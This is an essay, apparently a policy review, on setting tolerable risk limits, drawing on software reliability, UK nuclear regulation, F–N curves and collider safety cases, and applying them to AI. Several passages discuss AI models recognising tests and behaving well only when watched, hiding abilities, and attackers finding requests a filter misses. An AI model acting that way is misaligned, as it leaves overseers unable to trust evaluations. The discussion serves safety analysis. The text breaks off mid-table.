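In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. They fitted a trend to an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the reliability that a flight-control system needs, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

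Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nobody can verify independence at the level required, because joint failures may be too rare to see in a century of testing and still common enough to push the failure rate above the target.

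Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers shouldn't give up on numbers altogether. He says they can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that only follows a coding standard may miss chances to reduce risk as ALARP requires. This is compatible with the earlier results as long as the required rate is modest.

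### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours, a claim that small has to rest on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report that claims a one-in-a-billion risk supplies only the first term on the right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if so, the total is

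(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The real risk is therefore about 1,000 times the claimed one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the original calculation would not help, because the risk would still be one in a million even if the report had claimed that disaster was impossible.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time. The safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of failing.

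That argument did have a flaw, which went unnoticed for the collider's first five years of operation. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be alive to observe it. The two researchers who corrected the mistake estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance that it is flawed.

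The chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong is usually the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. It is small for an ordinary new airliner, because the aircraft resembles thousands of others that fly safely. There is much less reason to expect it to be small for an AI system with abilities that no earlier system had. If the developer's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 1 in 1,000 to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the developer would need separate evidence for that.

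The true risk can be far higher than an estimate of one in a billion but only very slightly lower, so unknown errors matter mainly in one direction. With an estimate of 30%, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it is harmless, because with no plausible mechanism for a disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one. They also allow for errors in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the estimated risk still rises from one in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

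Their main remedy is to find several arguments that don't share assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. Its arguments were that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would do no harm, because otherwise cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars.

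### Rankings, margins and barriers

A risk estimate can be far too low and still help an engineer decide what to fix. If engineers calculate that one fault causes 50 accidents per million years and another causes 2, the first deserves more attention even if both figures are five times too small. NASA used its Shuttle model mainly to rank risks in this way, according to *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues. But a ranking is no help if the largest danger is missing or badly underrated, and such dangers caused both shuttle losses.

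Benjamin and colleagues suggest allowing for such dangers with a margin that depends on how new a system is and how rushed its makers are. The last column below applies their margins to a target of 1 in 10,000.

| Type of programme | Unrecognised risk, relative to known risk | Computed rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | about 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
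| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety far behind schedule | up to 9 | 1 in 100,000 |

Most of the evidence comes from rockets. The third row describes the Shuttle, and the last describes the early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya launchers. Many people would put AI development in one of those two rows, but even that comparison is favourable to AI, because rocket engineers could learn from failure. In the programmes the paper examines, the risk of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights as engineers removed the cause of each loss.

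Using independent barriers makes a developer less reliant on any one estimate. A developer can show by testing that each of two barriers fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes only 3,000 trials of each without a failure. If the barriers are independent, together they fail less than once in a million. As the voting programs and the diesel generators showed, the assumption of independence is the weak point, so the barriers should work in different ways. For example, a filter and a limit on what the system can physically reach are a better pair than two filters trained on the same data.

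### Risk models for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Anna Wisakanto and others that draws on practice in nuclear power and aviation. Assessors start with a system's abilities, knowledge and available tools, trace how each might lead to harm in society, and then judge the severity and likelihood of each path. This forces them to consider dangers beyond those they already had in mind. But they often have to rely on judgement where a nuclear engineer could look up a figure, such as the failure rate of a valve.

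Malcolm Murray and colleagues have gone further in quantifying risk, mainly for cyberattacks. They model an attack as a series of steps and ask experts how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The experts base their answers partly on AI models' scores in hacking tests. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

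Multiplying uncertain estimates can produce a very wide range. A model might multiply four quantities, each of which could plausibly be three times higher or lower than its central estimate. If the errors are independent, the product could plausibly be nine times higher or lower, so with a central estimate of $100 million a year, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million. If all four quantities are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81. Experts who rely on the same test scores may well err in the same direction.

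Outsiders can check the model's predictions, at least for cyberattacks, which are common. If it predicts 1,000 successful attacks a year and investigators find 100, someone can correct it. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which a model of rare disasters must also predict smaller, more frequent ones. The check is harder to apply to a loss of human control over AI, because no such event has been recorded and minor misbehaviour by today's systems may have different causes from a catastrophe involving much more capable ones.

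*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of data doesn't set AI apart. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must work with rough, contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good argument against ignoring a risk until it can be measured. But a probability good enough to justify a precaution may be far too rough to show that a company meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

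Most reliability calculations assume that failures happen at random, as when a pump breaks down. AI also breaks this assumption, because an attacker looks for the one request that a filter misses and then uses it repeatedly. A filter that stops all but one in a million randomly chosen dangerous requests could still fail close to 100% of the time against a determined attacker.

A developer can run a million copies of a test far faster than an aircraft maker can fly a million hours. If none of them fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3 per million requests. But a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day at that rate. The result also applies only to the version tested, and only if the tests resemble real use.

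Clean test results may not show how a model ordinarily behaves, because a capable model, unlike an aircraft or a reactor, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 300 of 3,000 clean results are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. Developers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know what share of their tests a model recognises.

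### Safety policies without probabilities

In 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argued that AI companies were claiming more confidence than they had earned. The paper is by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. They reviewed the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March of that year. None of the policies set out a way to estimate the probability of harm, before or after safeguards, or specified how much remaining risk the company would accept.

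The companies mostly listed the dangers they could foresee and promised to test for them. According to Collman and colleagues, this implicitly treats every unlisted danger as negligible. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that ability well enough. A company could reasonably leave out a danger it had estimated to be very unlikely, but a lack of understanding is no evidence that a danger is unlikely. Collman and colleagues also object that companies treat test results as a measure of what a model can do, when a test shows only the minimum. Users may later find ways to get more out of the model, and a model may hide some of its abilities.

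This is the same mistake that Benjamin and colleagues found in Shuttle assessments, which left out dangers that nobody had yet recognised. The Shuttle also suggests a difficulty with the remedy, because NASA's managers had a number and it made the agency more confident than its engineers. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the figures companies publish, and say this is largely the purpose of publishing them, since outsiders can then see which assumptions are wrong. Outsiders can only do this if a company also publishes how it reached its figure.

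Their own position is less consistent. They believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, and that nobody should need a detailed risk assessment to see it. The companies could fairly ask them to justify that belief in detail too.

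## From 1987: limits on the risk to one person and on accidents that kill many

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, published his report in 1987. British law already required the station's operator to keep reducing risk until further measures became unreasonably expensive, but nobody had stated how much risk could remain at that point. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risk that nuclear power stations could impose on individual workers, individual members of the public and society.

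HSE responded in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. It extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE called a risk "tolerable" when people live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is keeping it under control. The word did not mean that the risk was negligible or welcome.

### Three regions of risk

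HSE's framework divides risks into three regions. A risk in the unacceptable region is too high even if the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, so the company must normally make the activity safer or stop it. In the tolerable region, the company may carry on as long as it reduces the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The same duty applies in the broadly acceptable region, but inspectors do not normally press for further improvements.

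HSE set the boundaries in terms of individual risk. The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* still uses the 2001 figures.

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million per year |

The workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as deep-sea fishing and some kinds of mining. HSE made the public's limit ten times stricter because neighbours of a plant do not choose the risk or earn a wage from it. That limit, 1 in 10,000, was close to the average risk of dying in a road accident at the time. HSE justified the figure of one in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. An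 extra one in a million would raise that risk by 0.01%.

A worker who spent 40 years at the limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Someone who lived beside a plant for 80 years at the public limit would have a 0.8% chance of dying because of it. If the yearly risk were one in a million instead, that chance would be 1 in 12,500.

HSE's limit for the public is 200 times as high as the American goal for early deaths near a reactor. But the American goal describes a level of safety that is good enough, while a company that meets HSE's limit must still reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable.

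The anchors describe risks that people have put up with, which is weak evidence of what they would agree to. A fisherman may accept a dangerous job because there is no other work in the village. The anchors also become outdated. The average British worker now has roughly a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying in an accident at work each year, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 permits about 250 times the average risk. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that its upper limits rarely decide a case, because an activity dangerous enough to reach them usually causes wider public concern first.

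Because HSE based the boundaries on actual death rates, ONR tells its inspectors to compare realistic estimates of risk with those boundaries. A company that makes pessimistic assumptions at every step could appear to breach a limit it easily meets. ONR also warns against averaging the risk of a dangerous period over the whole year. A month of repairs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year adds only about 1 in 12,000 to a worker's risk for the year, but the company has to justify that month separately and cannot do so just by saying it is short.

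### From one death to many

A limit on the risk to one person does not restrict how many people a single accident can kill, so regulators need a separate limit on societal risk, which they usually express with an F–N curve.

To draw the curve, an analyst lists a plant's possible accidents and adds up the frequencies of all those that would kill at least *N* people. Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents:

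- 5 deaths, once in 500 years
- 60 deaths, once in 20,000 years
- 500 deaths, once in a million years

For *N* = 50, the analyst adds the last two frequencies and gets 0.000051, or about 1 in 19,600 per year. For *N* = 100, only the last accident counts, so the frequency is 1 in a million per year. Both axes of the graph are usually logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten.

HSE's 2001 criterion is a single point on such a graph. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this on its studies of Canvey Island and its judgement of what society had been prepared to tolerate there. Canvey Island is on the Thames estuary, and its refineries and fuel stores stood close to homes. The Concorde regulators had reasoned similarly when they treated the accident rate of existing aircraft as good enough for new ones.

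The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is a line that covers accidents of every size from ten deaths upwards:

permitted frequency of *N* or more deaths = 0.001 / *N*² per year

The chemical plant in the example easily meets HSE's criterion. Under the Dutch guideline, its accidents that kill 60 or more are about 180 times too frequent, and the one that kills 500 is 250 times too frequent. The Dutch government treated this limit as a guide, and local authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it if they explained why.

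ONR's criterion for nuclear sites is stricter than HSE's. In ONR's draft principles, accidents that would kill 100 or more people are unacceptable if their total frequency at a site is above 1 in 100,000 per year, and inspectors stop asking for improvements below 1 in 10 million. ONR counts cancer deaths that occur years later and far from the site, so a radiation release can count as causing 100 deaths even if it kills no one in the first week.

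Besides meeting a frequency target, ONR wants companies to show that the worst releases are either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. They should use evidence about the design as well as calculated probabilities. This resembles the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is calculated to be.

### What the slope of the line means

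On a logarithmic graph, the Dutch limit is a straight line with a slope of −2, so the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Engineers often extend HSE's single point into a line with a slope of −1, where the permitted frequency falls only tenfold. The table shows how much the choice of slope matters.

| Deaths, at least | HSE's point, slope −1 | HSE's point, slope −2 | Dutch guideline |
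|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a billion |

A slope of −1 gives every death the same weight, whatever the size of the accident. If a plant's risk follows such a line exactly, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people cause as many expected deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. With a slope of −2, the larger accidents are allowed to cause only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. In effect, a regulator who uses a slope of −2 gives each death in a 1,000-death accident ten times the weight of a death in a 100-death accident.

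A steeper line is not necessarily stricter. Through HSE's point, a line with a slope of −2 would allow five times as many accidents that kill ten or more as a line with a slope of −1. The Dutch guideline is strict mostly because of its starting point, which allows ten deaths only once in 100,000 years.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

A large accident can do harm that the death toll doesn't measure. One accident that kills 1,000 people may do more damage than ten that each kill 100 in different communities, because it may leave a town without its hospital, its employers or anyone to run it. Van Dantzig doubled his estimate of flood damage to allow for such harm. A large accident may also make people stop trusting an entire industry. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, including many that the tsunami had not touched, and had to import fuel to replace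 their electricity.

Another argument for a steep line is that it provides a margin for error in the estimates for large accidents. Engineers have seen many small accidents and few large ones, so they are more likely to miss a way in which a large one could happen.

The main argument against a steep line is that it can lead to more deaths. The Dutch guideline allows accidents that kill 100 people to cause ten times as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 1,000. A company could meet the guideline by replacing one rare danger with several smaller ones that kill more people on average. Victims of the smaller accidents would also have good reason to object that the guideline gives their lives less weight.

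Giving extra weight to large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one process is certain to kill a particular worker out of 100, while another has a 1% chance of killing all 100. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. A regulator who cares mainly about avoiding large accidents would prefer the first process, even though one worker bears all the risk. A limit on individual risk would prohibit that process, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of limit.

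The weights also become absurd at the scale of a global catastrophe. With a slope of −2, if a death in a ten-death accident is worth $10 million, a death in a million-death accident is worth about $1 trillion.

Some extra weight on accidents that kill many people is justified, but the reasons for it do not imply a slope of −2. A regulator can include a ruined town or a closed industry in the estimated harm, and can allow for missing accidents with a stated margin on the probability. Others could then challenge each adjustment, whereas a fixed exponent combines them in one number that nobody derived from either.

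Even a line with a neutral slope is a poor way to choose between two plants, though it's useful for spotting one that could cause an intolerable disaster. Extending HSE's point at a slope of −1 gives a limit of once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills 1,000 people. A plant whose only accident would kill 1,000 people once in 90,000 years fails, though it causes 0.011 expected deaths a year. A plant that stays just under the line for every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths passes, yet it causes about 0.075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

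### From a risk of death to a radiation dose

To give engineers something they can measure, ONR converts risks into radiation doses. At the standard model's 5% risk of death per sievert, the dose that corresponds to a broadly acceptable risk is

1/1,000,000 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year

ONR adopted this figure as its "basic safety objective" for anyone living near a nuclear site. Each of its nine numerical targets has such an objective, below which inspectors need not pursue improvements, and a higher "basic safety level", above which the risk is unacceptable.

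The dose is very small. Fingleton points out that a passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about 0.08 millisieverts, four times as much, and that the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where more radon gas seeps out of the ground, the average is 8.3.

On the same model, the average British dose adds about 1 in 7,400 to a person's risk of death each year, which is above the public limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE's limits apply to risks that an employer creates and could reduce, so exceeding the limit does not make this risk intolerable by HSE's standards. But the comparison shows that the objective is far below any risk that people could notice or that doctors could detect in a population.

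The legal dose limit for workers, 20 millisieverts a year, corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the most that HSE would tolerate for workers. The legal limit for the public, 1 millisievert, corresponds to 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk that HSE would tolerate for the public. ONR's objective for employees who work with radiation is also 1 millisievert, which corresponds to 50 times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

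### How a guide became a target

In the 2025 review, Fingleton complains that companies and inspectors treat the objectives as requirements. Officially, inspectors use an objective only to decide when to stop asking questions. Defenders of the system make this point, and ONR's current draft principles state that the risk framework has no legal status. Fingleton replies that ONR also describes the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that companies and inspectors both take the words "target" and "objective" literally.

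ONR's older rules gave companies another reason to aim for low risk. Even after a company met an objective, the law required it to make any further improvement that was reasonably practicable. Meeting the objective reduced the inspector's work, but it did not guarantee that the company had met its legal duty.

The figures have also tightened as the industry improved. ONR's predecessor lowered several dose objectives in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although estimates of the danger from radiation had barely changed. A company that reduces its doses can therefore expect a stricter objective later. Fingleton calls the resulting costs substantial but gives no figure for them here. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new station beside Sizewell B, argues instead in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that ONR already regulates proportionately, generally speaking.

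The review's recommendation 6 says the government should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and revisit the definition periodically. Ministers would also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless they had strong and compelling reasons not to. Fingleton considered a fixed "safe harbour", a level at which a company's duty would end, and decided against it, though his proposed presumption comes close to one. Under recommendation 7, regulators would then revise their numerical targets to match the government's definitions and international practice.

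In July, ONR (2026) itself proposed renaming the objectives "regulatory focus levels" and telling inspectors not to seek improvements once a plant meets them. It would also raise the annual dose figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts for people living near a site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for employees on site who do not work with radiation.

The new name addresses Fingleton's complaint about the old one, but the new figure for the public does not fit the framework. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts is a risk of 5 in a million per year. ONR's draft still places the edge of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million and defines the regulatory focus level as that edge. To be consistent, ONR would have to accept a risk five times as high or adopt a different model of radiation risk. ONR instead justifies the figure by the doses that sites produce and by how accurately people can measure them.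 The 2006 reductions had the same weakness, since they too followed industry practice rather than a judgement about risk.

The practical danger is slight. If 10,000 neighbours each received 0.1 millisieverts every year, the model would predict one extra death every 20 years, compared with one every 100 years at the old figure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against adding up such tiny doses to predict deaths, because the model is too uncertain at that level.

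### The missing verdict on tolerable risk

In March 2026 the UK government promised to appoint an independent panel of experts to define HSE's terms for the nuclear sector, rather than define tolerable risk itself. The panel was to report by June and could not reopen the framework, the legal dose limits or the model of radiation risk. Before it began work, ministers had called the best-known figure, 0.02, "overly conservative". They also reserved the right to take further action if the panel's advice did not achieve what recommendation 6 intended.

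On 27 July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and planned to update its risk framework once it had them. No findings appear to have been published by early December 2026, so there is still no official answer to whether one in a million remains the right boundary. ONR may revise its principles again after the revision due in December.

### Who may set the limit

HSE, a regulator, wrote the present limits at the request of a public inquiry. ONR traces its accident targets to arguments at such inquiries and to official statements comparing the risks of different activities. A regulator knows how to turn a limit into doses and pump failure rates, and it does not need to win an election. But it has no mandate to decide how much risk a country should accept in return for electricity.

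Fingleton bases his case that ministers should set society's tolerance for risk on this point. He argues that regulators have had to set it because ministers failed to. He estimates that one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but regulators cannot consider this benefit when they decide about a particular plant. HSE wrote in 2001 that it would be "quite proper" for the government to consider such wider benefits.

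However, ministers also want the reactors. Fingleton assigned recommendation 6 to three departments, one of which promotes nuclear power and another of which runs the nuclear weapons programme. He also reports concerns that ONR would lose independence if it answered to a department that promotes nuclear technology, but he doesn't recommend which department it should answer to. The same concern applies if such a department writes the limit. In their policy brief, Stirling and Johnstone suggest that a less visible reason for the reforms is military pressure to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines.

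No American minister has an equivalent role, but the president has intervened more directly. According to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the NRC plans to drop its duty to minimise radiation doses as part of changes that President Trump ordered while seeking more nuclear power for AI data centres.

Britain may also hand the question to a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would settle major nuclear decisions. *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists defining acceptable risk among the commission's suggested powers. ONR supports creating the commission, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The commission would also have duties to promote speed and keep costs down, so it would not be a neutral judge of safety either. In *The Nuclear Regulatory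 Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), barristers at 39 Essex Chambers expect that risks which would now stop a licence application may become acceptable, and they raise the possibility of tension between the government and ONR.

The people exposed to a risk have the strongest claim to be heard, because they may die from it. Workers can sometimes bargain over danger through their unions or leave for another job. A plant's neighbours have less power, but giving each a veto would let one household block a power station that serves millions. Workers and neighbours have little formal part in the British reforms so far. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* lists officials, regulators, industry figures and members of Fingleton's taskforce among those overseeing the programme, but no representatives of workers or local residents.

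Elected ministers should set the limit in public, and an independent regulator should estimate the risk and enforce the limit. Voters can remove ministers for a bad choice, and a regulator that does not depend on the project can tell voters what risk they are being asked to accept. A public inquiry like Layfield's gives the people exposed a chance to challenge both the limit and the risk estimate. This arrangement works less well when an accident could kill people in other countries, because they cannot vote for or against the ministers who set the limit. An AI catastrophe could put nearly everyone in that position.

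## From 1999: attempts to price a risk to everyone

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its new particle collider, and some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. They worried most about strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn every nucleus they touched into more of the same material. Safety limits written to protect people living near a plant were little help, because this risk fell on everyone alive, and someone had to decide what probability of killing six billion people was acceptable.

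Scientists at Los Alamos had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis gave strong physical reasons why it could not, but no probability. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than 3 in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced a probability to compare with that limit.

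### What the Moon and the stars could prove

The physicists who reviewed the danger at Brookhaven thought basic physics ruled it out. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a strangelet could do harm only if four conditions held, each of which they considered unlikely: strange matter was stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge.

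The reviewers also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter, which limits how easily collisions can make a dangerous strangelet. The reviewers' result for the collider depended heavily on assumptions they had to make about how strangelets form and whether the particles survive landing on the Moon.

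Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used stars instead. When two cosmic rays collide head-on in space, any strangelet they make would move slowly and could end up inside a newly forming star, which it would later blow up. Astronomers see at most about five exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Even if strangelets caused a large share of those explosions, the chance of making one could be no more than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. The new machine would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so

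2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 500 million per year

The table gives the published bounds for the collider's planned ten years of operation. The last column multiplies each one by six billion people.

| Evidence and assumptions | Chance of catastrophe is below | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
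| Stars, Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound doesn't support that, because a risk of 1 in 500 million per year adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

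### Kent's objection

The Brookhaven reviewers were no more careful in their first version. Their bounds were weaker, and they described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the reassurance and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no effort to get it approved again.

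His main argument is that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everybody amounts to about 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. The small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad if people dislike large disasters at least in proportion to the number killed. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but regulators also multiply probability by deaths whenever they compare a rare accident with a common one.

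Kent then worked out a limit from existing policy. British radiation rules required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it fell below one in a million per year, and such an accident would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Extinction would also prevent future lives. If Earth supported ten billion people at a time for another billion years, each living 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people alive now. Counting these lives equally with present ones tightens the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

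Other rules give very different answers. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 people, extended in proportion to deaths, allows an accident that kills six billion once in 600 billion years. The Dutch guideline, which gives extra weight to large accidents, allows it at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻²³ per year. Neither rule was designed for extinction, and limits that differ by a factor of more than ten billion are a poor guide to policy. But the best of the collider bounds, 1 in 500 billion per year, is slightly too high to meet even the extended HSE limit, the looser of the two.

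Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate. The true risk may well have been zero, and failing to prove that it was below 10⁻¹⁵ is no evidence that it was higher. Some physicists also argued that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and the main bound from the stars limits the risk of the collider destroying the Earth to a fifth of that rate. However, people could have chosen not to run the collider, while they cannot yet eliminate the risk from asteroids.

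The better objection is that Kent's limit doesn't account for benefits. He conceded part of this, noting that a discovery might one day save many lives, and that even a small chance of that could outweigh a chance of disaster as low as 10⁻¹⁵. A very strict limit sacrifices little when an experiment mainly produces knowledge of subatomic particles, but the same limit on a technology that might cure cancer could cause more deaths than it prevented.

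### Posner's price for humanity

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, put the benefits in. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he tested whether the Brookhaven collider was worth its cost. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, sets out the calculation, which covers ten years and discounts later sums:

- Research benefits: $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in total. Posner admitted that he had plucked the yearly figure out of the air.
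- Construction and operation: $1.7 billion.
- Chance of extinction: 1 in 10 million per year, or one in a million over ten years.
- Cost of extinction: $50,000 for each of six billion people, doubled to allow for future lives. That makes $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting.

The expected cost of extinction is $500 trillion divided by a million, or $0.5 billion. The collider's net value is therefore 2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −$0.1 billion, and Posner suggested that it might not be worth running.

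Johnson shows how easily the answer changes with the assumptions. Using benefits of $350 million a year and $35,000 per life, which are no less reasonable, he gets a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out the doubling for future lives, but the gain is still about $950 million when it is included.

Johnson's more important criticism is of Posner's value of $50,000 per life. Studies of dangerous jobs implied about $5 million, a hundred times as much. Posner used the lower figure because he thought that people demand disproportionately little, perhaps nothing, to accept a tiny risk. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was, and that analysts shouldn't copy people's mistake of ignoring tiny risks. He is right, at least for a risk that everyone shares. If six billion people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death, an analysis that copies them leaves out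 about 6,000 expected deaths.

At $5 million per life, extinction costs $30 quadrillion. When Johnson includes future lives, at $129,000 per year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth, the cost rises to $3.87 septillion. He points out that American courts generally award no damages for death itself, only for relatives' losses and for suffering beforehand, so by this measure a quick end to the world might cost nothing. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little use here.

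That goes too far. The calculation can be run backwards, to find the largest chance of extinction at which the collider is still worth having. Without the risk, it gains $0.4 billion on Posner's figures. At $5 million per life, and with no allowance for future people, it breaks even if the chance of extinction over ten years is

$0.4 billion ÷ $30 quadrillion = 1 in 75 million

The main bound based on the stars, 1 in 50 million, is slightly too weak to guarantee this. A laboratory that knew the figure in advance could have judged how much more evidence it needed.

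### Losses without a limit

Posner considered a single disaster of a fixed size, but the harm from most dangers could range from minor to extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from such a danger may be infinite, depending on how quickly disasters become less probable as they get worse.

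Suppose people's welfare is −1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption and today's level is 1. Losing nine-tenths of consumption lowers welfare by 9, and losing 99% lowers it by 99. The table compares a "fat tail", in which each worse disaster is a tenth as probable as the one before, with a "thin tail", in which it is a hundredth as probable.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of welfare | Fat tail: probability | Expected loss | Thin tail: probability | Expected loss |
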